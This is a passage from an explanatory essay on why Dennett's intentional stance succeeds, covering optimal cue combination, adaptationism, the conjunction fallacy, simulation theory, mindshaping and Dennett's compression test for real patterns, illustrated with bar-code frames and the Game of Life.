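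This is good evidence because the experimenters measured each sense separately and then used the rule to predict the weights and precision, without adjusting it to fit the results. But they tested only four people, and the seen and felt heights never differed by more than 11%. Ernst and Banks thought that with a larger difference, people might disregard one of the senses. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) point out that the near-optimal results came from experiments where people saw and felt the object in the same place. An ideal observer should also be reluctant to combine sight and touch if they seem to come from different objects. Helbig and Ernst (2007), in *Optimal integration of shape information from vision and touch*, extended the test from size to shape.

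### Could anything refute it?

Ernst and Banks could easily have got a different result. In an earlier experiment, people held a square while viewing it through a lens that made it look rectangular, and the shape they perceived depended almost entirely on sight. If sight always dominated, people would have kept trusting it when the dots were noisy, and the prediction would have failed.

But a failed prediction wouldn't have refuted the design explanation in general. The experimenters could have said that people were adapted to some other goal or environment, or that combining the senses takes too much effort. Anderson's last step allows such revisions, and with enough of them a researcher could make almost any behaviour look optimal. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), Simon and other critics complained that the theorists were telling "just-so" stories, inventing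 an environment to fit the data.

One way to answer the complaint is to measure the environment independently. Anderson and Lael Schooler did this for memory in 1991, using headlines from the *New York Times*. They treated each word in a headline as something a reader might have to remember to decide whether to read the article. Words recurred in a pattern similar to the one Anderson had assumed, and this predicted the general pattern of human forgetting, but the database was too small for exact predictions. In 2023, Anderson and others used much larger collections of Twitter messages and Reddit comments, which led them to change the model and gave precise predictions for new experiments. The change counts in favour of the method, because it shows that the model can be tested against better data about the environment. According to OECS, however, most models of this kind still lack hard evidence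 about the environments they describe, and most explain results researchers already had.

If good design is why the intentional stance works, the stance should work better on a strong chess program than on one that picks legal moves at random. It should also work better on an animal in its usual habitat than in one its ancestors never met and, provided we know what a learner is trying to do, better on the learner after practice than before. If none of this were so, we would have to look for another reason why the stance works.

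Saying that a system "does what it ought" explains its success only if we have evidence of what it ought to do besides what it does. Otherwise the phrase just restates the success. Simon similarly pointed out that calling white the best fur colour for the Arctic only describes what sort of creature would survive there. It becomes an explanation when we add natural selection or a similar process, because we can then say that darker animals were easier to see and left fewer young.

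### The dispute over adaptationism

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1979 that biologists were too quick to assume good design. They attacked what they called the adaptationist programme, which explains the features of organisms as adaptations, favoured by natural selection because they were useful. According to Queller (1995), they complained that biologists divided organisms into parts and gave each part its own function, when the real explanation lay in the organism as a whole. They named this habit the "Panglossian paradigm" after Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who always finds a way to believe that this is the best of all possible worlds.

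Their main example came from St Mark's in Venice. Where the arches under its dome meet, they leave tapering triangular spaces called spandrels. Any dome set on round arches produces spaces like these, whether or not anyone wants mosaics, though the mosaics at St Mark's fit so well that the spaces look as if they were designed to hold them. Features of organisms can also be by-products. Blood is red because of the chemistry of the molecule that carries oxygen, and we need not suppose that redness itself was ever useful.

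The more of our behaviour is a by-product, the less we can predict by asking what would be useful. Dennett (1983), in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*, accepted that the intentional stance and adaptationism rest on similar assumptions, and he defended both. He compared Gould and Lewontin's arguments to those of Skinner, who had objected to explaining behaviour by mental states. We can easily invent a belief and a desire to explain anything an animal does, just as we can invent a use for any feature of its body. Dennett thought such arguments showed what can go wrong when people use these methods carelessly, but were not a fundamental objection to either.

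Dennett illustrated the careful use of the stance with vervet monkeys. Suppose a monkey gives an alarm call when it sees a leopard. If it calls because it wants the others to know about the leopard, we might expect it to keep quiet when it is alone or when the others have clearly seen the leopard too. If it calls just as often in those situations, we have reason to doubt that it wants to inform anyone. The intentional description helps us decide what to look for, and what we find could show that the description is wrong.

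*Adaptationalist imperatives and panglossian paradigms* (1985) offers a different defence, arguing that the supposed faults are essential to any research programme built on what it calls an "extremal" theory, such as natural selection. In an extremal theory, some quantity is as large or as small as it can be. In optics, for example, light usually takes the quickest path between two points. If a ray seems to take a slower one, a physicist will look for something in its way before giving up the principle. A biologist who sees our wading bird eating small worms when it should ignore them may likewise look for something the model left out, such as the risk of meeting a hawk while it searches. This is reasonable if she then checks whether the bird is pickier when there are no hawks about, but if she doesn't, Gould and Lewontin's complaint applies.

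In *Three kinds of adaptationism*, Godfrey-Smith separates claims about what selection has actually done from what he calls methodological adaptationism, the policy of looking for good design when studying organisms. The policy could be worth following even if many features are by-products, just as a detective may be wise to follow every clue though most lead nowhere. Dennett's defence of optimality assumptions supports the policy well. The design explanation requires more support, because it depends on people and animals really having come to do what suits their circumstances.

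However, it doesn't require every feature to be an adaptation. The colour of blood doesn't affect whether a hungry friend will go to the kitchen. Nor does selection need to have shaped each behaviour directly. A chess player can learn to protect her queen even though nobody's ancestors survived by playing chess well. Chater and Oaksford likewise note that rational analysis leaves open whether evolution or learning fitted us to a task. Gould and Lewontin's argument is another reason to think "guarantees" was too strong a word, but it is much less of a reason to doubt that people usually do things that serve their goals.

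### What good design leaves open

The brain could turn two estimates of a bar's height into a judgement of 51 mm without storing the variance of each sense, working out the weights and then taking an average. A computer program could follow those steps, but Ernst and Banks described another way.

Suppose one group of neurons responds to the height you see and another to the height you feel. Each neuron has a preferred height but also responds more weakly to others. A clear view produces a sharp peak of activity around one height, while a vaguer sense of touch produces a broader peak around another. If the brain multiplies the two patterns height by height, the result peaks closer to the sharper of the two. With bell curves centred on 50 and 55 mm and standard deviations of 1 and 2 mm, the new peak is at 51 mm, the average of the two heights with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the view gets worse,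 the first curve spreads out and the combined peak moves towards the height you feel. No neuron has to represent these weights or the variance of either sense.

The program and the neurons would make the same judgements, and the design explanation would be equally true of both, as it was of the two thermostats. It gives us reason to expect people to rely more on whichever sense is more reliable at the time. It can also rule out some kinds of machinery, such as a brain that always gave sight the same weight. But we can't infer from it that there is an internal state for each quantity in our calculation, or for each belief we attribute to a person. To find out which method the brain uses, researchers would have to record from the neurons, or find conditions difficult enough that the two methods fail in different ways.

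## If people are often irrational, why do the predictions still succeed?

According to the design explanation, the intentional stance works because people mostly believe, want and do what they ought to. The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that people often reason badly, that everybody knows this, and that we predict their behavior anyway. Sometimes we even predict their mistakes. If he is right, people's rationality can't be the whole reason the stance works.

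### The boy at the lemonade stand

Dennett had claimed that when someone does something unexpected, we first suppose that they didn't hear, didn't see or wanted something else, and question their rationality only if those explanations fail. Stich thought this was wrong. If a boy at a lemonade stand gave him two cents too little in change, Stich would assume that the boy was not yet very good at sums, rather than that he thought a quarter was worth 23 cents or wanted to cheat him.

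Stich also imagined an astronaut who sets his controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. Perhaps the on-board computer was down and he miscalculated the setting by hand. Or perhaps he could see a nearby asteroid through the window but forgot to allow for its gravity. Both explanations are ordinary, but neither could be true of an ideally rational agent, which would draw every conclusion that follows from its beliefs. Desires raise a similar problem, since a man who knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives may still buy a bar at the checkout and eat it.

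Stich concluded that if believers had to be ideally rational, we could not describe people's irrationality, and psychologists who study bad reasoning would be talking nonsense. Dennett accepted that, strictly speaking, the intentional stance can't predict lapses in rationality. A chess player may predict, for example, that her opponent will forget about the knight once she moves her queen. Dennett thought she was relying on a loose generalisation about human weakness, and that anyone who made it rigorous would end up predicting from the design or physical stance.

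Dennett (1981), in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, replied to the lemonade example by adding detail. Suppose a glass costs 12 cents, and the boy takes a quarter and hands back 11 cents. If you point out the mistake, you can expect him to look surprised, blush, apologise and give you two more cents. You expect surprise because he believed he had given the right change, and a blush because he doesn't want to cheat anyone and knows the sum was easy. These predictions all treat him as rational. It is harder to say what he believed when he handed over the 11 cents. He might have thought that 25 minus 12 is 11, that a dime is worth 12 cents, or that he had picked up 13 cents. Dennett doubted that there had to be an answer. To explain the slip, we would have to look at how the boy does sums.

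I would not call either of them simply wrong here.

Both of them have a point. "He's bad at sums" is a useful everyday explanation because it lets you predict more mistakes when somebody buys three glasses. But being bad at sums is a limit on what the boy can do with his beliefs, not a belief or desire itself, so anyone who uses it to predict his mistakes is already relying partly on the machinery explanation. The design explanation still covers why he took the quarter, poured the lemonade and tried to give change at all.

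### Linda the bank teller

Occasional slips do little harm to the design explanation, because even a well-designed system makes random errors. Errors that most people make in the same direction are more of a threat. The best-known example concerns a rule of probability, that two things can't be more likely to be true together than either of them is alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so a woman can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. People who judge otherwise commit the conjunction fallacy.

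In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They wrote the description to fit a feminist but not a bank teller. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". A similar problem concerned Bill, a dull man who might be an accountant, play jazz as a hobby, or both.

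The participants ranged from undergraduates with no training in statistics to doctoral students who had taken several advanced statistics courses. Each person ranked the full list for one character and, for the other, saw a list with either the combined statement or its two parts, but not both. Three groups, two characters and two kinds of list gave 12 comparisons, and in all 12 the combined statement received a higher average rank than its less likely part. *Analyizing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact* (Veloz and Sobetska, 2024) reports that when participants chose between only the two statements about bank tellers, 85% picked the feminist one.

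Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging how well Linda matched their idea of a typical feminist bank teller, a shortcut they called the representativeness heuristic. Another shortcut is to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. One group of students estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" appear in four pages of a novel, and their median answer was 13.4. Another group estimated how many seven-letter words have "n" as the sixth letter, and their median answer was 4.7, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

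Critics suspected that people misunderstood the question. Someone who sees both statements might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. But Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, points to a 1983 version in which each participant saw only one of the two statements, in a list of five. The feminist bank teller's average rank was 3.3 and the bank teller's was 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. Others have suggested that people take "and" to mean "or", or don't use "probability" as mathematicians do. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) answers them with experiments that used bets, never mentioned probability and made the meaning of "and" clear. The error became less common but did not disappear.

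The conjunction fallacy replicates fairly well for Linda, though not for every character. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated a 2001 study in which Kahneman and one of his critics, Ralph Hertwig, jointly tested their disagreement. The new study was preregistered and had 1,032 participants. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a single description. The average was 9.9 for bank tellers and 18.8 for bank tellers and feminists. These averages cannot both be right, although no participant contradicted herself, since each judged only one description. Changing the wording to "bank tellers and are feminists" made almost no difference. For James, a dropout from a bohemian family, the estimates were 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for Republicans and artists, so there was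 no fallacy.

How often people make the error also depends on how researchers ask the question. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) collects several earlier results, which the table combines with those above.

| Task | People who make the error | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two statements about Linda | 85% | Veloz and Sobetska |
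| Rate each statement from 0 to 100 | 70% | Marshall and Meins |
| Place a bet, or choose from three options | 10–50% | *Surprisingly Rational* |
| Estimate how many people in 100 fit | 22% | Marshall and Meins |
| Choose between one player and a team drawing poker chips | 9% or 29% | Marshall and Meins |

In the poker-chip task, a single player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag, while a team of two wins only if both players draw blue. If one teammate's bag has two blue chips out of ten and the other's has eight, the team's chance of winning is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Only 9% of adults wrongly backed the team when the single player was likely to win, but 29% did when the single player had just two blue chips, a 0.2 chance of winning.

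*Surprisingly Rational* suggests, more charitably, that people may reason roughly as probability theory requires, but with random noise in their estimates. Noise will often reverse the order of two close probabilities, such as 0.2 and 0.16, but rarely that of 0.8 and 0.16. It should not push the error rate much above half, because when two things seem equally likely, noise will make each seem likelier about half the time. The paper therefore treats rates of 80% or more as inflated by other features of the experiments. If that is correct, much of the conjunction fallacy looks like imprecision in a good design. The Linda results that exceed half still need another explanation, such as representativeness.

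Nobody knows how often people make this mistake in everyday life. Veloz and Sobetska found that 4,080 articles had cited the 1983 paper by 2016. Only 272 contained experiments on probability estimates, and 37 reported the estimates properly. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that mild incentives reduced the error significantly.

Even so, the fallacy rules out the strong premise that people believe whatever they ought to, given their evidence. No evidence about Linda could make the combined statement more probable than one of its parts. People were still predictable when they made this error, since Tversky and Kahneman expected it and wrote their descriptions to produce it. They could not have predicted it from what people ought to think, but they did assume that participants would understand English, believe what they read about Linda and try to answer the question.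 The fallacy is compatible with the weaker premise that people mostly believe what they ought to, which is enough for ordinary predictions about kitchens and milk.

### Can selection favour false beliefs?

Stich also attacked the argument that natural selection must have made us rational. Selection favours useful beliefs, he pointed out, and false beliefs are sometimes more useful than true ones. An animal that falls ill after eating a berry might do well to believe that every similar berry is poisonous, even if most are harmless. An invalid way of reasoning can also give true answers most of the time. Judging by representativeness works well when we assume that a person in a police uniform is a police officer, but it misleads us in the Linda problem. Selection could easily favour such a shortcut over careful reasoning.

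In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), Ryan McKay and Dennett asked whether selection had ever favoured a false belief because the belief itself was helpful. They separated false beliefs that come from a breakdown, such as delusions after brain damage, from those that a working mind produces. They argued that most of the second kind are side effects of limits that evolution could not remove without doing more harm than good.

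The cautious animal is a weaker example than it seems, because it could avoid the berries without believing that they are poisonous. Suppose a safe berry is worth 2 units of energy, a poisonous one costs 100, and the chance of poison is 5%. On average, eating one yields:

0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100 = −3.1

An animal should leave a possibly poisonous berry alone even if it correctly believes the berry is probably safe. Similarly, people who fasten their seat belts don't usually believe they are about to crash. McKay and Dennett concluded that many supposed cases of useful false belief might just be cautious action.

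They thought the best candidates were positive illusions, the mildly flattering views that many people have of their own abilities, health prospects and children. Someone who overrates her chances of recovery may cope better with her illness, and perhaps even recover better. If this is the main exception, evolution gives us less reason to doubt the truth of people's beliefs than Stich suggested, and we can allow for the exception when we predict what a proud parent will do. But this doesn't answer his point about shortcuts that usually work, because a creature can reach mostly true beliefs by illogical methods.

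### Starting from the ideal and revising downward

Dennett could also keep ideal rationality as a starting point and correct for people's limits. In an early version of this idea, he reasoned that a perfectly rational system would make every valid inference, while something that made none would have no beliefs. Real creatures lie somewhere between, but he saw no principled way to say where. He compared choosing a point to adding a rule to chess that allows up to a certain number of illegal moves per game. He later granted that people correct their predictions with what they have learned about one another, but insisted that they add this knowledge to a basic framework of what people ought to think and do.

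In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak set a lower standard of rationality, on which a believer must make some of the useful inferences from its beliefs but need not make them all. No physical system could make them all. Even using a truth table to check 138 independent beliefs for contradictions means going through every combination of true and false, and there are 2<sup>138</sup> of these, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>41</sup>. Cherniak calculated that a computer that checked each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton would need about twenty billion years.

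Two of Stich's cases show why the difficulty of an inference matters. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that leads to an explosion. His data implied that the operation was dangerous, but nobody could have known this until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. Otto has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashes. He sees the light flash and does nothing, then says that evacuating never occurred to him. We excuse Oscar, but we don't believe Otto's explanation. An ideal reasoner would have drawn both conclusions, whereas a minimally rational person would normally draw only the easy one.

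"Some of the inferences" is too vague to predict much, so Cherniak thought we also needed a theory of which inferences people find easy. Resource-rational models try to supply something like this. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out the approach in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), where they ask which method of thinking would give a person the best results after accounting for the time and effort it takes.

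Suppose you estimate a quantity by averaging *n* independent guesses. If the variance of a single guess is 100, the variance of the average is 100/*n*. If each guess costs you *c* in effort, measured on the same scale, you should choose *n* to make this total as small as possible:

100/*n* + *cn*

The best number of guesses is 10/√*c*, where *c* is the penalty for each guess. When *c* is 4, you should make five guesses, and the variance will be 20. If you are in a hurry and *c* is 25, you should make only two and accept a variance of 50. So a well-designed thinker should make larger errors under time pressure, and anyone who knows the penalty for further thinking can predict roughly how much larger.

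Such a model rescues the design explanation if researchers can measure mental effort separately and then use it to predict where errors will occur. Marshall and Meins found that adults who thought aloud made fewer errors about people like Linda, as you would expect if they had been taking a shortcut to save effort. But thinking aloud made no difference to errors about poker chips, so a defender can't explain every conjunction fallacy this way. A defender who claimed that the poker chips required some other kind of effort, with no other evidence of it, would be telling the kind of "just-so" story that Simon complained about.

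Redefining rationality can make the explanation just as empty. Stich noted that if "what people ought to believe" meant whatever natural selection had favoured, it would be true by definition that evolved creatures believe what they ought, unless they malfunction. But we could no longer use logic and decision theory to make predictions. We would have to study each creature's physiology, surroundings and history instead, and the intentional stance would lose its main advantage. Dennett avoided this definition. In *Making Sense of Ourselves*, he also declined to equate rationality with perfect logic, and used the word as a general term of approval for good thinking. This leaves him free to revise the standard, but he says less about what it is.

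Each limit we add to the ideal, such as a short memory or slow arithmetic, is a fact about how the person works inside. A heavily revised model may predict people better than the ideal does, but the person's actual machinery will then explain more of its success.

### Predicting others by using your own mind

Stich suggested that we measure other people against ourselves, not against an ideal. We readily attribute to others the mistakes we know we make, such as slips in arithmetic, but a mistake like Otto's baffles us because we can't imagine making it. This matches our reactions to familiar and unfamiliar errors better than Dennett's early claim that we always look for missing information first.

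The main early papers on a related idea, now called simulation theory, are Robert Gordon's *Folk Psychology as Simulation* (1986), Jane Heal's *Replication and Functionalism* (1986) and Alvin Goldman's *Interpretation Psychologized* (1989). On this theory, I predict what you will do by pretending to have your beliefs and desires, letting my own mind work out what to do, and attributing the result to you instead of acting on it. This requires only that my mind work much as yours does, so I don't need a theory of how people think or an assumption that they are rational.

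Goldman borrowed an example from Kahneman and Tversky. Two men share a car to the airport and arrive half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people who would be more upset, 96% said the second man. It seems unlikely that they all knew a law of psychology about near misses, and the second man has little reason to be more upset, since both men lost the same thing. People probably predicted his reaction by imagining themselves in his place.

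Dennett doubted that simulating other people could work without a theory. If he pretended to be a suspension bridge and asked himself what he would do in a high wind, he wrote, his answer would depend on how much he knew about bridges. He asked why pretending to have somebody else's beliefs should be different. Goldman answered that we share a relevant process with other people but not with bridges. If my decisions come from the same kind of process as yours, I can use mine to predict yours without knowing how it works, just as I can test how a recipe will turn out in your oven by trying it in an identical one.

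Stich and Shaun Nichols became two of the theory's main critics. They cited an experiment from the psychologist Ellen Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975), in which office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their ticket, and others took the one they were given. When Langer's team later asked what they would sell it for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96. Stich and Nichols argued that people who hear about the experiment don't expect this result, but would if they were simulating, because their own minds should produce the same bias.

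A simulation theorist can reply that hearing a short description is not much like holding a ticket you picked yourself, so the imagined situation leaves out whatever causes the bias. This is reasonable, but it could excuse any failed prediction unless we have an independent way to tell when people have imagined a situation well enough. Heal's version is less vulnerable, because she claimed only that we can follow other people's reasoning about a subject by thinking about that subject ourselves. Later, Anton Kühberger, Josef Perner and colleagues (1995) tried several times to reproduce the difference in prices and could not get one as large as Langer's. The effect may therefore be small or absent, so people's failure to predict it settles little.

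Better evidence for simulation comes from cases where our own knowledge misleads us about other people. In a 1990 experiment by Elizabeth Newton, people tapped the rhythm of well-known songs on a table and guessed that listeners would recognise about half, but the listeners recognised only 2.5%. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and apparently failed to set it aside when they guessed. A theory of other minds could contain the same error, but simulation gives a reason to expect it.

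If simulation theory is right, and we predict other people by imagining ourselves in their place, then some predictions succeed because people are similar rather than because they are rational. I can predict that you will forget your umbrella, or fall for the Linda problem, because I would. For predictions like these, simulation replaces the design explanation. It adds to the machinery explanation, since it requires two people to have similar machinery but doesn't describe that machinery. Simulation can't explain why the stance works on a chess computer, which finds its moves quite differently from its human opponent. The stance still works there because both are trying to win and the computer is good at it.

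### Making ourselves predictable

Other philosophers argue that people are easy to predict partly because they try to be. Victoria McGeer, in *The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology* (2007), compares learning to talk about beliefs and desires to learning chess. Someone who learns the rules can understand other players' moves, and also starts to make moves that they can understand. Similarly, if you tell a friend that you think smoking is disgusting, she will expect you not to light a cigarette, and may well complain if you do. You know this, so you have a reason not to smoke, or to explain yourself if you do.

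Tadeusz Zawidzki developed this view at length in *Mindshaping* (2013). Mindshaping is the way people make one another more alike and more predictable, including by imitation, teaching, enforcing norms and holding people to what they say about themselves. Zawidzki argued that it had to come before much of our skill at working out what others think, because so many combinations of beliefs and desires could produce an action that people couldn't hope to guess the right one quickly unless something kept them similar. If everyone in your town drives on the left, queues at the bakery and goes home at six, you can predict what strangers will do without working out their beliefs and desires each time.

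This adds to both sides of the lemonade dispute. The boy hands over the missing two cents because he has learned that people who give the wrong change should put it right. His arithmetic may be worse than it should be, but customers, parents and teachers will correct it, and he will correct himself when he notices a mistake. Other people can also correct errors in reasoning. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* found that a much smaller proportion of people made the error when they could consult others, especially in groups of three. That experiment didn't test mindshaping, and the groups may just have been more likely to include someone who saw the answer. But outside the laboratory, people often talk to others before they decide.

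Mindshaping mostly supplements the design explanation. Pressure from other people, like natural selection, individual learning and engineering, brings behaviour into line with what we expect. Mindshaping also weakens the claim that evolution made each of us rational on our own, because some of our good sense may depend on living among people who hold us to it. The norms need not be sensible to make behaviour predictable. You can predict that a lawyer will wear a tie to court on the hottest day of the year, though neither his comfort nor his argument requires one.

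The view hardly changes the machinery explanation, because it doesn't cover how a brain learns or follows a norm. It also doesn't explain why we can predict that a mouse will avoid a cat, since mice don't make commitments to be consistent.

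## What makes a pattern in behaviour real?

A gambler at a roulette table may see a pattern in the reds and blacks when there isn't one. Dennett thought that talk of beliefs and desires describes a real pattern in what people do, so he needed a way to tell real patterns from imagined ones. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed a test that applies to any data. A pattern exists in some data if there is a description of them that is shorter than a list of every item, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

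The test comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. A series of digits is random if the shortest computer program that produces it is about as long as the series itself. A very short program could print 01 repeated half a million times, but a program to print the results of a million coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, would almost certainly have to contain all million digits. Dennett added that any series that isn't random has a pattern.

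Whether a series has a pattern doesn't depend on how it came about. If a coin landed alternately heads and tails a million times, the result would have a pattern even though luck produced it. Such luck is very rare, because each program prints at most one series and there are far fewer short programs than long series. Fewer than one series in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten digits, so chance is a poor explanation for a series whose description saves hundreds.

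No general method can calculate the length of the shortest description, so although finding a shorter description proves that a pattern exists, failing to find one doesn't prove that there is no pattern. An example from Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, shows how easy it is to miss one. He compares three descriptions of the series 0110111001101110, counting one bit for each digit in the rule and one for each digit the rule gets wrong. (A bit is the information in a single choice between two possibilities.) "01 eight times" takes 2 + 10 = 12 bits, "01101111 twice" takes 8 + 2 = 10, and writing out the whole series takes 16, so the second is the best of the three. But the series also contains a better pattern, which is there whether or not anyone lists it. The series is exactly 01101110 written twice, which takes 8 bits with no errors.

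### A bar code with mistakes

Dennett's main illustration was a set of six pictures, which he called frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed each row as ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to make five black bars like a bar code. It also printed some dots in the wrong colour at random. One frame had only a few wrong dots, and another had so many that nobody could see the bars.

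You can describe any of these frames by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by giving the rule for the bars and the numbers of the dots that break it. Dennett didn't work out how long the second kind of description would be, but a number from 1 to 900 takes about 10 bits, so naming nine wrong dots takes about 90 bits. Naming 225 takes about 2,250 bits, far more than listing all 900 colours. Yet Dennett counted a frame with a quarter of its dots wrong as having a real pattern, and readers could see the bars.

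A better code solves this problem. When you name the wrong dots one by one, you waste bits on the order in which you name them. There are about 10<sup>21</sup> ways to choose nine dots from 900. You could number all of these ways in advance and send only the right number, which takes about 70 bits, plus a few more to say that nine dots are wrong. In general, if a fraction *p* of the dots are wrong, an efficient code needs about 900 × *H*(*p*) bits for the exceptions. *H* is the binary entropy, which measures how uncertain you are about a yes-or-no question when "yes" has probability *p*:

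*H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub> (1 − *p*)

The table applies this formula to Dennett's frames. The figures are estimates and do not come from his paper.

| Dots wrong | Naming each wrong dot (bits) | Efficient code (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (9 dots) | 90 | 73 |
| 10% (90 dots) | 900 | 422 |
| 25% (225 dots) | 2,250 | 730 |
| 50% (450 dots) | 4,500 | 900 |

You also need perhaps 50 bits to state the rule for the bars. With a quarter of the dots wrong, the efficient description is still over 100 bits shorter than the plain list, so the pattern is real. With half of them wrong, it is slightly longer than the list. If you had to name the wrong dots one by one, you would lose the saving at just 10% noise. Whether you save any bits therefore depends on the code you use, so it matters that Dennett asked only for some shorter description to exist.

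Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces a similar comparison that Tyler Millhouse made with real image files. He used six images with increasing amounts of noise, each 65 KB before compression. Compression reduced the first to 1 KB and the middle ones to between 19 and 58 KB, but did not shrink the noisiest.

A faint pattern may need a lot of data to pass the test. If 40% of the dots were wrong, the efficient code would save only about 26 bits on a frame of 900, fewer than it takes to state the rule. On a frame of 90,000 dots with the same bars and noise, it would save about 2,600. Similarly, you might find no pattern in what a stranger does in five minutes, but a clear one in what he does in a year.

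If you both know the six frames, you can send a whole frame with a single letter, but Dennett argued that a fair code must be able to describe every possible frame. There are 2<sup>900</sup> of these, so most of their names would be about as long as the list of dots. Chaitin, in *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity*, raised the related objection that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. For example, a computer with a built-in command for bar codes would need a shorter program. But you can make one computer imitate another by adding a fixed number of bits to the program, and these matter less as the data grow.

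The noise in Dennett's frames also raises a problem, because it came from a short program, as a computer's "random" numbers usually do. Anyone who knew that program and its starting number might be able to describe even his noisiest frame in fewer than 900 bits. By his own test, that frame would then have a real pattern, although the pattern would not be a bar code and nobody could see it.

Whether people notice a pattern is a separate question from whether it is real. The bars stand out because human eyes and brains are good at detecting edges. If you wrote the same dots as a string of digits in base 16, most people would see a jumble. What people notice also depends on what they know. Expert chess players can glance at a position from a real game and remember it accurately, but they do much worse when the same pieces are scattered at random. Beginners find both equally hard. Dennett concluded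 that other creatures might easily see patterns that we miss, and that these patterns would be there all along.

### How much error is worth accepting?

A shorter description often leaves more errors to correct. *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) illustrates this with the height of the sea. The simplest pattern is a slightly flattened ball, about 20 km higher at the equator than at the poles, which oceanographers explain by the Earth's rotation. Uneven gravity adds broad hills and valleys, so the sea is some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents and winds add much smaller differences, such as the 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal. Describing only the ball is brief but gets the height around Iceland wrong, and the description grows much longer as you add details, down to every current, to reduce the errors.

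Dennett imagined two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the colour of the next dot in a series. Jones bets on the bars and accepts that he will sometimes lose. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he loses less often, but each prediction takes him much more work. Suppose Jones is right 75% of the time and Brown 95%, and both bet £1 at even odds. On average, Jones gains 50p a bet and Brown 90p. If Jones can place two bets for every one Brown places, Jones will make money faster.

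Dennett thought that Brown's and Jones's patterns were both real. Brown might call Jones's pattern a mere appearance, but Jones can reply that he couldn't get rich by betting on it if it were. In Dennett's view, which pattern to use depends on how quickly you need an answer, how much effort you can spare and how dangerous a mistake would be. Engineers make the same kind of choice when they use Newton's mechanics to design a bridge, although Einstein's is more accurate.

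You can also compare the two patterns by their total description length, the length of the rule plus the length of its corrections. Over 900 dots, Jones's corrections would take about 730 bits and Brown's about 258, so Brown's description is shorter overall unless his rule is more than about 470 bits longer than Jones's. This comparison can favour Brown even while Jones is earning more. Gładziejewski makes the same distinction. How far a rule compresses the data is a mathematical fact, but people's goals and limits determine which compression is best for them.

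### The Game of Life

The dots have only one kind of pattern, whereas we can describe a person as a body, as a set of working organs or as someone who wants lunch. To show how patterns at several levels can exist in the same thing, Dennett used the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It has no opponents and no winner. You start with a grid of square cells, switch some of them on, and let a single rule decide what happens at each tick of a clock. For every cell, count how many of its eight neighbours are on:

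- If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, the cell will be on at the next tick.
- Otherwise, it will be off.

Suppose three cells in a row are on and everything else is off. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it goes off. The cells just above and below the middle one each have three, so they come on. The row has become a column, and at the next tick it will become a row again.

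An arrangement of five cells called a glider changes shape at each tick, but after four ticks the original shape reappears one cell further along a diagonal. The glider appears to travel, although cells only turn on and off and none of them moves. You can predict that after 400 ticks it will be 100 cells further along the diagonal, without applying the rule to a single cell. The prediction is slightly risky because something might be in the way. An obstacle called an eater, for example, destroys a glider in four ticks and then returns to its original shape.

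With enough parts like these, you can build a universal Turing machine, a simple kind of computer that can run any program. The writer William Poundstone calculated that one that could also copy itself would need about 10<sup>13</sup> cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and anyone far enough away to see all of it would see only a hazy glow.

Since this machine can run any program, it can play chess against itself. Dennett described three ways to predict what it will do. From the physical stance, you apply Conway's rule to every cell at every tick. You will never be wrong, but you have to compute the state of trillions of cells, hundreds of thousands of times. From the design stance, you identify which groups of cells stand for which symbols, then follow the program. This is much quicker, but you will be wrong if a stray glider damages the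 machine. From the intentional stance, you identify which groups stand for which chess moves and look for the best move. If a rook can safely take the queen, you predict that the stream of gliders standing for "rook takes queen" will appear. You may be able to do this in your head, but you will be wrong if the program plays badly.

This example supports Dennett less directly than the frames do. Everything that happens on the grid follows from its starting state and Conway's rule, so these two together describe the machine's whole history without error, and far more briefly than a list of every cell at every tick. That saving doesn't depend on mentioning chess. Thinking about chess mostly saves calculation, which Dennett described as compression too. But a short description can still take a long time to use. A few lines of code will print the first trillion digits of pi, but only after a great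 deal of computation.

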